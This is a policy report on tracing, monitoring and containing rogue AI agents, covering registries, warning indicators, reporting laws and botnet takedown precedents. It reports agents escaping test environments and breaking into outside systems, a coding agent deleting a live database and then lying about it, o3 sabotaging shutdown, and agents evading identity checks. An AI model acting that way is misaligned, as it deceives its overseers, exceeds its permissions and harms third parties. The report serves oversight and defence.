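*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which treats an agent as a registered object, somewhat like a vehicle, rather than a legal person. It places every obligation on an identified person or company. The public registry has an entry for each agent but contains no names. A separate system, the control plane, holds the agent's live legal status, which covers what it may do, under which contracts, and whether anyone has withdrawn its authority.

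Software called a legal interlock applies these terms before each act they cover. It confirms that the running system matches the registered one, then allows the act, blocks it, forwards it to the control plane for a decision or sends it to a responsible human. If a company lowers its travel-booking agent's spending limit from $2,000 to $500 at noon, the interlock should block a $900 booking at 12:05, whereas an ordinary company register would show only that the company exists.

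An A-corp registry could also record spending limits and expiry dates, so the two proposals overlap. AULA goes further by checking acts against contracts and legislation, including open-ended standards such as whether a message is misleading, which a designated human or model would judge. This makes AULA harder to build, but more useful if it works. The proposal acknowledges that badly drafted terms could do more harm than good. Control plane operators would also have great power over other people's agents, and the proposal leaves open how governments should regulate them.

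So far, the claims that AULA would prevent particular failures are based on its design, and simulations to test them are under way. The proposal also invites governments and companies to confidential commercial discussions about building it, which is another reason to wait for results.

### Checking the action instead of the agent

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes letting AI agents plan freely but giving them no power of their own to carry out designated high-risk actions. Similarly, an institution can let a doctor prescribe a controlled drug without knowing how she reasons, by requiring a patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence.

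To put new software into service, for example, an agent first declares the action to a central hub, which returns a random identifier for that request and a list of the evidence required. The agent then collects signed statements from independent sources, called oracles. One confirms that the software passed its tests, another that at least two people approved the code, and another that a scan found no serious weaknesses. Each statement contains the request's identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse old evidence. The hub verifies the signatures and applies a fixed rule, refusing by default. If the evidence is sufficient, the hub carries out the action or issues a narrow permit for it, and records the decision in a log that outsiders can check.

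The rule in this example accepts any agent that presents the right evidence, so nobody has to decide whether seventeen copies are one agent. But it gives a victim less help with tracing, because the log shows why the hub allowed an action and may not show whose agent asked. A rule could fix this by also requiring proof of who the agent's principal is. The prescribing rule already comes close, because the licence it requires belongs to somebody.

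The scheme covers only actions that someone has designated in advance. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that an agent could also divide a harmful plan into steps that each pass. The time needed to gather evidence is reasonable before a major software release but excessive for every web search. His proof of concept shows that the parts can work together, but not how well they would resist a determined attacker.

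### Agents with no identifier or a stolen one

| Scheme | Agent with no identifier | Agent with a stolen identifier |
|---|---|---|
| A-corp | Businesses that check refuse it | The check passes, and the trail leads to the A-corp that lost the key |
| AULA | Parties using AULA refuse it, but it can still run elsewhere | The check should fail, because the thief's system doesn't match the registered one |
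| Attestation | The hub refuses designated actions unless the agent has the evidence | Stealing an agent's identity gains little, but stealing an oracle's key lets the thief forge evidence |

Lacking an identifier hinders an agent only if someone checks for one. An agent that exploits a software flaw, as OpenAI's agents did to escape their test environment, bypasses such checks. An agent can also bypass attestation unless the hub is the only way to carry out the action. Identity checks could still limit what an intruder does next, because renting servers or moving money usually means dealing with a business.

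A stolen identifier is worse for tracing than none, because it sends investigators to the wrong party. The A-corp is the most exposed to this problem. It cannot plead that an AI exceeded its powers, which gives its managers a strong reason to protect their keys. Read literally, though, the same rule makes the A-corp responsible for what a thief does with those keys. Arbel and colleagues would punish the use of false credentials, but that requires finding the thief first. Under AULA, possessing a credential confers no authority by itself. How often thieves would still succeed is one of the questions its designers have left for simulation.

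A splinter group may not need to steal anything if its members can already give orders to an agent. When the four breakaway engineers give orders to their company's agent, its identifier is genuine but leads only to the company. Investigators then have to find out who inside the company gave the order. AULA would help where an act needs human approval, because it records the name of the person who gave each approval. An attestation rule could require approval from someone outside the group.

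### Refusing unidentified agents

An unidentified agent has fewer ways to keep operating if businesses refuse to let it open an account, buy computing power or sell its work. The benefit grows as more businesses refuse. When businesses admit only identified agents and one of those agents causes harm, the victim can use its identification to start looking for the person or body behind it.

Some banks already block outside agents from customer accounts. *Law at the Speed of AI* quotes Jeff McMillan, a former head of AI at Morgan Stanley, who says there are "no agreed standards yet for how a bank verifies an agent". A blanket block shuts out honest customers' agents as well as thieves', so a working identity scheme could widen access.

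How much privacy is lost depends on who can see the principal's name. Arbel and colleagues compare their scheme to a card payment, in which the shop learns that the card is valid, the bank knows whose it is, and a court can order the bank to disclose the name. AULA keeps names off the public registry, though the other party may learn the name from what the agent presents. Hiding names protects privacy only partly, because businesses that compare records could use a fixed identifier to link everything an agent does, and someone's travel, purchases and medical questions may be enough to identify them. Whoever holds the names also becomes a target for hackers and for governments that want to know what people have been reading.

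Arbel and colleagues say that people acting for themselves would face no new identity checks. This is hard to guarantee, because an agent without credentials can use a website the way a person does. A business that has to refuse such agents may make its visitors prove that they are human, which would burden people who have never used an agent.

Registration would be hardest for people with few resources, such as a student running an open-weight model or someone whose country has no digital identity system that foreign registries accept. If businesses share liability for agents they fail to verify, they will probably refuse agents they are unsure about.

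A narrower rule would avoid much of this. Arbel and colleagues suggest a lighter version limited to high-risk areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure. The rule should also cover renting large amounts of computing power, since agents need it to run. Reading a public web page should not require an identity check, which would expose what people read and do little to stop an intruder.

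## Warning signs and duties to report

Someone has to notice an agent before anyone can trace it, and in 2026 noticing sometimes took months. It requires knowing what to look for and having access to the right records. Whether anyone outside the company then finds out depends largely on what the law requires the company to report.

### Deciding in advance what to look for

Intelligence services use a practice called indications and warning to spot an attack before it comes. American analysts developed it during the Cold War, when they worried about missile launches and military build-ups. Analysts list in advance what an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as moving fuel and field hospitals towards a border. Each item on the list is an indicator, and evidence that it is happening is an indication. An indication can set off a response that commanders have already planned.

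*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies this practice to AI. The paper, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, draws on interviews, two crisis exercises, and four closed meetings with AI companies and researchers. It proposes seven indicators, and who can observe each one depends mostly on who holds the records.

| Indicator | A sign to look for | Best placed to see it |
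|---|---|---|
| Scheming (covertly pursuing the wrong goal while seeming to obey) | Missing or inconsistent written reasoning | Developer |
| Manipulation of users or other AI systems | Behaviour that changes with how susceptible the target is | Deployer, sometimes users |
| Deception | Different answers in tests and in real use | Developer and deployer together |
| Self-preservation | Hidden errors, or tampering with a shutdown script | Developer or deployer |
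| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Unexpected network connections or requests for permissions | Deployer, cloud provider or victim |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that only looked right in training) | Good test results, then harmful behaviour in new situations | Deployer and users |
| Model and behaviour drift | Unlogged changes to the model, or a slow decline in following safety rules | Developer |

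A victim or a cloud provider may see strange connections, but neither can usually read the agent's reasoning or compare its behaviour with its test results.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found one indication of self-preservation when it tested whether models would let their computer shut down during a task. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions reduced the sabotage but did not eliminate it in some models.

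Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, indications appear only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 includes repeated incidents with a common pattern. The conditions for Level 4, "severe", include widespread incidents, strategic concealment, measurable harm, and three or more indicators in a single case. At Level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work.

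The levels need sharper definitions before anyone can act on them. The coding agent that wiped a company's live database also created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find three indicators in that case: deception, self-preservation and scheming. The wording leaves unclear whether any one of the Level 4 conditions is enough. If so, this accident alone would justify a severe warning. Apollo Research put the same accident in its lowest category. The paper that defines the levels takes no position on which one the world has reached.

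It also leaves practical responses to later publications, apart from recommending that companies keep monitoring models after release. This is a large gap, because a warning is useful only if someone knows what to do about it. OpenAI's alert of 27 June was an indication, but the company had no clear rule for acting on it. OpenAI's later rule is to pause the activity unless staff can quickly show that a severe alert is false, which is the sort of planned response that the military practice requires.

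### Watching from outside

Developers may not look hard for problems in their own models, or may keep quiet about what they find. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 23 June 2026) therefore examines how much outsiders could detect with open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information. It draws on literature about intelligence, cybersecurity, AI safety and governance, and on anonymous interviews with 14 practitioners. Its main result is a list of 12 observable traces, rated by how feasible they are to monitor and how much they would reveal. The study did not test a detector.

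The study covers two threats. The first is an agent that escapes and gathers resources for itself. The second is an agent that an institution has deployed properly but that goes beyond what its operators intended. In December 2025, for example, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was assigned a routine bug fix, decided to delete and rebuild a live system, and caused a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues consider the second threat more urgent because today's AI already has the capabilities it requires.

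They give priority to three methods:

- **Reading public transcripts.** Users often post their conversations with AI systems, and analysts can search them for deception or scheming.
- **Following infrastructure.** Analysts can look for systems that make unexpected connections or copy themselves to new servers. The most capable models need at least eight to sixteen specialised chips, so an agent on a home computer usually has to send its reasoning to one of a few cloud providers.
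- **Comparing words with actions.** An agent may give its operators a plausible account of its work that leaves out much of what it did. Doing far more than a task requires is another warning sign.

The best data behind the study come from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that analysed more than 183,000 transcripts. It found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, or about four per thousand transcripts. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period. But people choose which conversations to post, so some of the rise could come from more people using AI or taking an interest in its misbehaviour.

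Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed loss of control, so they did not validate their methods against real incidents and have no tested false-alarm rate. The interviews give reason to expect many false alarms. Describing years of attempts to flag unusual server and browser behaviour automatically, a security engineer said, "we never really succeeded at that". Hand-picked known patterns worked better. Another interviewee thought looking for technical differences between agents and humans was futile, since both increasingly use the same devices and websites.

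If rogue agents were rare, even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it checks a million agent runs a day, of which ten are rogue. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. Analysts would receive about 1,009 alerts a day, and fewer than one in a hundred would be real.

Bollinger and colleagues argue that outsiders can use all three methods without help from AI companies or intelligence services. But they themselves rate the feasibility of detecting unexpected connections or replication as "low" unless a regulator provides access. Traffic to cloud providers is also visible mostly to the providers themselves. And when a developer tests an agent on its own servers, the agent's reasoning may never cross an outside network.

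When the study appeared, agents had already carried out at least four of the 2026 break-ins, including the one at Medicare five days earlier, but none was publicly known. Open-source monitoring could still find patterns in how people use released models, but it is a poor way to learn what happens inside a laboratory. One interviewee thought companies were very unlikely to share such data voluntarily and saw regulation as the only realistic way to get it.

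### What companies must report

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act resembles it but is not yet in force: the official text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as its effective date. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with such a law. All three define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. An incident qualifies if it is one of the following:

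- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The statutes define such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
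- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if the developer designed the test to bring out that behaviour.

The state laws cover "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and requires developers to report any "serious incident". The Act does not set a deadline in days for these reports, but the EU's code of practice does. The European Commission published the code in July 2025, and developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act.

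| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | In force; enforceable against these developers since 2 August 2026 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment |
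| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the event |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

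Both state laws also require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Under the code, a company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved.

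New York lawmakers originally set much higher penalties, $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment cut them, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The reduced penalties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine could never exceed 0.2% of the developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the RAISE Act sets no civil penalty if they don't.

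### An intrusion found after three weeks

Suppose a large Californian developer is testing an unreleased model this December. An agent leaves the test environment and enters a server at a German machine-parts company. It reads some configuration files and a staff phone list, but damages nothing. The developer finds the intrusion in its logs 21 days later.

Under SB 53, the developer probably doesn't have to report the imaginary intrusion. Nobody has died or been injured, and the damage is far below $1 billion, so only the rule on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena applied that rule to the Hugging Face intrusion. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, and that the test arguably wasn't designed to bring out such deception. But they thought it was hard to show that an intrusion with limited financial harm and no injuries demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe.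 According to Mission Local, a California emergency services official said at a hearing in August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold". The imaginary intrusion is milder. If the agent had also falsified its logs, it would have deceived the developer, but the developer could still dispute that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

The RAISE Act doesn't apply in December. It would probably make no difference in January either, because its shorter deadline matters only if the incident is reportable. If it were, the developer would have until day 24 after the break-in to tell New York and until day 36 to tell California, because both deadlines run from discovery, three weeks after the break-in. A company that monitors its agents badly therefore has more time after a break-in to report it than one that catches them at once.

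Other duties in the state laws might still lead the developer to disclose the intrusion. Large developers have to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, by default every three months under the RAISE Act. An assessment might mention the intrusion, though the reporting rule doesn't require it. Large developers also have to publish a safety framework and follow it. If this developer had promised in its framework to review its test logs every day, the state could penalise it for failing to do so, even though it owed no incident report.

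The European answer is less certain. The intrusion doesn't look like a serious incident under the Act, since it caused no serious harm and a machine-parts company is unlikely to be critical infrastructure. A developer that has signed the code might have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, but it is debatable whether reading a few files is "serious". The Act also generally excludes testing before a model goes on the market, so it might not cover an unreleased model at all. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue in *When AI Agents Attack* that the EU wrote its rules for human operators and static software, and this case fits them poorly.

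### What the victim must report

The German company has duties of its own, because data breach law applies whether the intruder is a person or an agent. The law firm HSF Kramer explains that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach by the security failure and its effect on the data. An organisation that controls the data must tell its data protection authority promptly, within 72 hours of learning about the breach if possible, and can send further details later.

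The GDPR duty to report a breach does not apply if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The company could probably rely on this exception if the agent had read a list of work phone numbers, although it would still have to keep a record of the breach. It would have a much weaker case if the agent had read payroll records. If the agent had read only configuration files containing no personal data, the GDPR duty would not arise.

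A separate EU law on cybersecurity, NIS2, covers organisations in specified sectors. They have to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month, even if no personal data is involved. An intrusion that damages nothing probably doesn't count as significant. In the United States, each state has its own breach law, usually limited to sensitive details such as a name combined with a social security number, so an American victim with a similar phone list would probably have no duty to report.

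The victim's reporting deadlines start only when it becomes aware of the breach, and in this example the German company hasn't noticed it. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act require the developer to report to a government office, not to the victim. The developer could therefore know about the break-in while the company is unaware that it might have to report it. A duty to notify the victim promptly would fix this, and would have addressed the nearly four-week wait before OpenAI contacted Services Australia.

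### Reporting more incidents

Arnold and Llerena want states to require reports of serious loss of control or model theft even when nobody has been harmed. They would also require reports of unexpected events, security failures, and signs of advanced ability in areas such as hacking. They argue mainly that a company often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or raised catastrophic risk until someone investigates. Present laws require a report only once the company has reached those conclusions, though the report is supposed to help the government reach them.

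Under a wider duty to report, staff may have to write reports while they are still trying to stop an intruder, and companies that test their models thoroughly will have more to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice first and details later, as well as minimum testing requirements so that companies can't avoid reporting problems by not looking for them. They would also let companies anonymise and combine some reports. These suggestions seem reasonable, though an anonymous report would not help a victim find out who had been in its systems.

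The reports need more detail too. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* text requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. An official would not learn from this how the agent escaped, how long it went unnoticed or whether staff had ignored earlier warnings.

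The public will see even less, because incident reports in California and New York are exempt from public records requests. California will share its reports with legislators and the governor, possibly without details that companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). California's emergency office will begin publishing summaries in 2027, and New York's office will follow in 2028. Secrecy is sensible while a security flaw remains open, but it is harder to justify once the flaw is fixed.

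California may soon require more. In November, a state report recommended wider incident reporting and mandatory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and also calls for the government to get enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face intrusion produced a lot of evidence, but officials got almost all of it because the companies chose to publish it.

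### Assessors inside the laboratories

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, announced that six METR staff would have employee-like access. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which set out agreements with the AI research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

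Such assessors could catch things that incident reports miss, because a company reporting on itself decides whether an event qualifies and how to describe it. In the imaginary case above, an assessor reading the logs might find the intrusion before the developer did, and could write about it even if no law required a report. An assessor could also look into near misses, or ask why staff had dismissed an alert.

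The agreements limit what the assessors can publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more restricted rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Redactions may be necessary to protect security details or trade secrets. A delay could do more harm than a redaction if a victim is waiting to learn who broke in.

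Limits on what assessors can examine may matter more than redactions. OpenAI's new assessors each work within an agreed scope. A narrow scope can leave out the most useful evidence, as it did when OpenAI limited METR's review of the Hugging Face intrusion to one week. Six people can't read all of Anthropic's hundreds of millions of transcripts, so they will have to rely on software to choose which ones to read.

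Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, but those examiners have legal powers, while METR relies on the access that Anthropic agreed to give it. California has begun to build a legal basis for outside checks. One new law covers independent organisations that verify AI systems, and another creates a register of AI auditors. If the state adopts November's recommendation to make independent oversight mandatory, it could also require assessors to report serious incidents directly to the emergency office, without waiting for the company to decide that an incident qualifies.

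## Cutting off a running agent

If an agent runs on one machine that its deployer controls, stopping it can be as simple as ending the program. Stopping it is harder if it has copied itself to other machines or holds log-ins to other people's systems. That requires containment, meaning measures that stop an actor from reaching further systems, accounts, money or computing power.

### What an agent needs to keep running

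Suppose a company's travel-booking agent exceeds its authority and starts a copy of itself on a server it rents with the company card. The copy depends on five things, which different people control.

| What the copy needs | Who can withdraw it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials, such as log-ins and signing keys | Whoever issued each one | Seconds for the issuer, but longer at other systems that accept them |
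| Computing power | The deployer on its own machines, the cloud provider on rented ones | Minutes, once the provider knows which account to close |
| Network access | The deployer, internet providers, and the registries that control domain names | Minutes on the deployer's own network, days or weeks across many countries |
| Money | Banks, card issuers and cryptocurrency exchanges | Minutes for a card, but cryptocurrency that the agent holds itself may take a police operation |
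| The model's parameters | The developer, if nobody else has them | Minutes for a model that only the developer hosts, never for a published one |

These times are rough estimates, and they exclude the time it takes to identify the agent and decide to act. In several of the 2026 break-ins, that took weeks or months.

Cancelling the card won't stop the copy immediately, because the server will keep running until the paid period ends. Closing the server account will stop it, unless it has already started another copy with a different provider. If the copies send their reasoning to a model that only the developer hosts, the developer can stop all of them at once by blocking the account they use. This is the best option when it is available, though if the account is stolen, the customer it belongs to will also lose service.

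Police already attack several of these points in one operation. The Qakbot botnet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals controlled remotely, had more than 700,000 victims. According to the Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, the authorities deleted the malware and seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. In March 2026, American investigators seized domain names and virtual servers behind four botnets containing more than three million devices (Krebs on Security, 2026).

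### Why a revoked credential may still work

A website proves its identity with a digital certificate signed by an organisation called a certificate authority. A browser can check the signature and the expiry date using the certificate itself. But the certificate won't show whether the authority has since revoked it, perhaps because someone stole the site's key. To find out, the browser needs an up-to-date list of revoked certificates, or it has to check with the authority.

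Some software never checks whether a certificate has been revoked. Other software checks but accepts the certificate if it gets no answer, because otherwise a fault at the certificate authority would make thousands of working websites unreachable. A thief who controls the victim's connection can therefore block the query and keep using a revoked certificate until it expires. This is one reason browser makers and certificate authorities agreed in 2025 to cut the maximum life of a website certificate in stages, from 398 days to 47 by 2029.

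Agent credentials have the same weakness. If the travel company revokes its agent's key at noon, a hotel that doesn't check for revocation will keep accepting the key until it expires, possibly a year later. If each key lasts only an hour, the company can refuse to issue the next one, and the agent will be locked out by one o'clock even at hotels that never check. But an hour-long fault at the issuer would also lock out every honest agent, which would be a nuisance in travel and could be dangerous in a hospital.

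It makes sense to vary the rule with the risk. A bank could ask the issuer before every large payment and refuse if it gets no answer, while a railway could let an agent look up train times with an hour-old key.

Short-lived keys still leave gaps. Many services check a key once and then keep the agent logged in, so the service has to end that session too. Keys the agent passed to sub-agents have to expire when its own do. Revoking an agent's own credentials also does not cancel the ones it has stolen. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used logins for Hugging Face accounts, which OpenAI could not cancel.

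### Taking over a botnet

Engineers have long experience of cutting off worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. One worm, Conficker, appeared in November 2008. Weeks earlier, Microsoft had released a fix for the Windows flaw that Conficker used, but many owners had not installed it. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes the attempt to contain the worm.

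The first version of the Conficker worm generated a list of 250 domain names each day, and infected computers checked them for new instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one of those names to reach the infected computers. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the list, so they could predict the names and register or block them first. The volunteers who did this came from Microsoft, antivirus companies, universities and the bodies that run the domain name system. They had no official sponsor and depended on the registries' willingness to help.

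The author responded within weeks. A new version chose from 50,000 names a day, spread over more than 100 countries' domains. The group had less than three weeks to get those countries' registries to cooperate. The new version also let infected computers pass updates directly to one another, without using a domain name. In April 2009, that version received an update that installed a spam program and fake antivirus software.

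Members of the group considered keeping the worm's author from gaining control of the botnet their biggest success. The April update shows that they did not fully succeed. The Rendon Group, whose account relies on interviews with 15 of the members, also acknowledges that the worm's author doesn't seem to have tried very hard to take control. The members considered cleaning infected computers their biggest failure. A year after the worm appeared, its early versions were still on between five and thirteen million machines.

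Blocking has to continue for as long as the infection does. In late 2008, the security firm FireEye registered domain names before the operators of another botnet, Srizbi, could. FireEye ran short of money after about two weeks, and the operators regained control. Botnets whose machines share commands directly are harder still to cut off. One such botnet, Sality, had been active since 2003 when an international operation disrupted it in 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

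The police had more power over Emotet, a botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to infected computers. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of its several hundred servers around the world (Eurojust and Europol's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021)). Each country's police acted on the servers in their own jurisdiction. According to the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, Emotet infected about 1.6 million computers, including more than 45,000 in the United States.

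The police replaced the malware on Emotet's servers with a file of their own, which infected computers downloaded as if it were a routine update. The file cut the computers' connection to the criminals but did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed. On 25 April 2021, the police uninstalled Emotet from the infected machines.

Emotet was back by November. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) explains that another botnet, TrickBot, was installing new copies of Emotet on computers it already controlled. TrickBot had survived a takedown in October 2020 that removed 94% of its core servers. Over the next 11 months, Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security firm Check Point found more than 140,000 TrickBot victims.

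### Deleting code from other people's computers

Taking over the servers doesn't delete the malware on the victims' machines, and many owners don't know it is there or can't remove it. In the United States, the FBI can get a warrant to delete it remotely without first asking the owners.

The authority comes from Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* describes amendments, sent to Congress in 2016, that let investigators search many computers in different judicial districts in one large investigation. The FBI must be investigating a computer-damage offence, and the computers must have suffered unauthorised damage and be in at least five districts. Under the warrant, deleting the malware counts as seizing it.

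The FBI used this power in April 2021 after hackers exploited previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs organisations' email. The hackers had left web shells, small scripts that let them control a server remotely. Owners removed thousands, but hundreds remained at the end of March. Under a 14-day warrant, the FBI copied each remaining web shell that one early hacking group had installed, then sent a command through it that made the server delete the web shell. The Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021) shows that the FBI had first tested the command on its own server and consulted an outside expert. The number of web shells is blacked out.

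The operation removed hundreds of web shells, but the Justice Department (2021) acknowledged that the operation did not fix the flaws in Exchange or look for other malware on the servers. A hacker could therefore break into an unrepaired server again. In April 2026 the FBI went further with hijacked home and office routers. The Justice Department said the FBI restored the routers' settings and blocked the hackers' original way in, though owners could undo the changes by resetting the router.

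An operation that ended in January 2025 removed a version of PlugX, malware that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used to steal files. This version spread on USB drives and received commands from a single server address. French police had gained access to the server, and PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. Whenever an infected American computer contacted the server, the FBI and the French police could send it that command.

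The FBI needed nine warrants, starting in August 2024, to keep deleting the PlugX malware from American computers for about four months. It kept the warrants secret at first so that the hackers would not learn of the operation and change the malware. The FBI deleted PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the Justice Department.

The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* for the ninth warrant reports that at least 45,000 American internet addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. One computer can use many addresses over time, so this doesn't mean that the FBI reached only a tenth of the infected machines. But in December 2024 the FBI still believed that many American computers had the malware. The command could not reach a computer that stayed offline or a USB drive that was unplugged.

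Other countries had to decide for themselves whether to delete PlugX. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data about their infected networks, 22 showed interest in deleting the malware, and ten went ahead.

### How fast removal has to be

A simple model shows why partial removal so often fails. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that n(t) copies of an agent are running on day t. During the day their number grows by a fraction g, and defenders then remove a fraction c of the total. The number left is:

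n(t+1) = n(t)(1+g)(1−c)

The number of copies falls only if (1+g)(1−c) is less than 1, where g is the daily growth rate and c is the fraction defenders remove each day, so c must be greater than g/(1+g). If the copies double every day, g is 1 and defenders must remove more than half of them daily. With 100 copies at the start, removing 40% a day leaves about 619 after ten days, while removing 60% leaves about 11.

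Delay makes the task much harder. If defenders act only once a week, they give the copies seven days to grow, and the share they must remove rises to 1 − 1/(1+g)⁷.

| Daily growth | Must remove more than this each day | Must remove more than this if acting once a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 48.7% |
| 25% | 20% | 79.0% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 94.1% |
| 100% | 50% | 99.2% |

A single large removal doesn't help for long either. If defenders removed 94% of the copies and then stopped, daily doubling would restore the original number in just over four days. The number of infections from Conficker's early versions was roughly steady by late 2009, as it is in the model when removal balances growth.

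The model assumes that g and c stay constant, which is unlikely. The last few copies may be the best hidden, so c would probably fall over time, and one surviving copy could start the growth again. Growth would also slow as computing power ran out. If 100 copies doubled daily, there would be 102,400 after ten days. If each copy needed its own eight specialised chips, the low end of the estimate for today's most capable models, they would need more than 800,000 chips, which an agent could hardly rent unnoticed. Smaller models could spread further before reaching that limit.

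Defenders can therefore reduce the number of copies by slowing growth as well as by finding more of them. If cloud providers and banks made it so hard to rent servers that daily growth fell from 100% to 25%, defenders would have to remove only a fifth of the copies each day, instead of half, to keep the number from rising.

### Where agents differ from malware

The FBI could test its PlugX command in advance because every copy of the malware would respond the same way. Conficker changed only when its author wrote a new version, which took weeks. An agent can look for another route as soon as one closes, as OpenAI's agents did after the July repairs. An agent may also interfere with its own off switch, as OpenAI's o3 did in most of Palisade's tests, so defenders can't count on a built-in delete command.

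Agents are easier to contain than the Conficker worm in one respect. Conficker avoided notice partly by using very little of a computer's power, and a large AI model can't run on so little.

Malware also does nothing useful for its victim, so the victim loses little by deleting it. An agent may be doing legitimate work while also doing something unauthorized. Suppose an online shop's agent handles refunds but has also started copying customer records to an outside server. Shutting it down would stop the copying but delay the refunds. The shop could first withdraw the agent's access to the records and the outside server, so that it can still pay refunds while staff investigate. If the agent found a way around those limits, the shop would have to stop it completely and would need people or other software ready to take over.

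The warrants used against malware may not fit rogue agents well. In both the Exchange and PlugX cases, the FBI relied on an offence that requires someone to knowingly send a program or command and intentionally cause damage. If an agent breaks into computers without a human directing it, there may be no such person. Investigators could probably still get a warrant while they had good reason to suspect a human attacker. A warrant may also be harder to get for a server that the agent rented in the ordinary way, because the agent may not have damaged it. The cloud provider could still close the account under its own terms.

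Rogue agents built on open-weight models are even harder to contain. Police might find and delete every running copy, but they could not recall the model's parameters from everyone who had downloaded them, and anyone with the hardware could start the model again. The developer can release a safer version, but users can keep the old one. With Conficker, by contrast, installing Microsoft's fix protected a computer from infection through the Windows flaw.

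Restarting the model doesn't necessarily bring back the same agent. The new copy would lack the old one's memory, log-ins and money unless someone had saved them, and it might behave well if its instructions were different. Containment can therefore end an incident, even though it can't prevent someone from using the same model to cause another. Refusing to publish powerful models would reduce that risk, but it would also keep them from defenders such as Hugging Face, which relied on one in July.

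A thief who copies a private model's parameters can create the same problem. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks possible security measures with help from more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and other organisations. The ten ranked most important include tamper-resistant hardware for storing parameters and protection for parameters while a model is running. Detailed permissions for AI agents came third. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells AI security services and was the contractor involved in several of the 2026 incidents. The paper discloses this conflict of interest, and independent reviewers checked the work for bias.

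### The Stop Rogue AI Act

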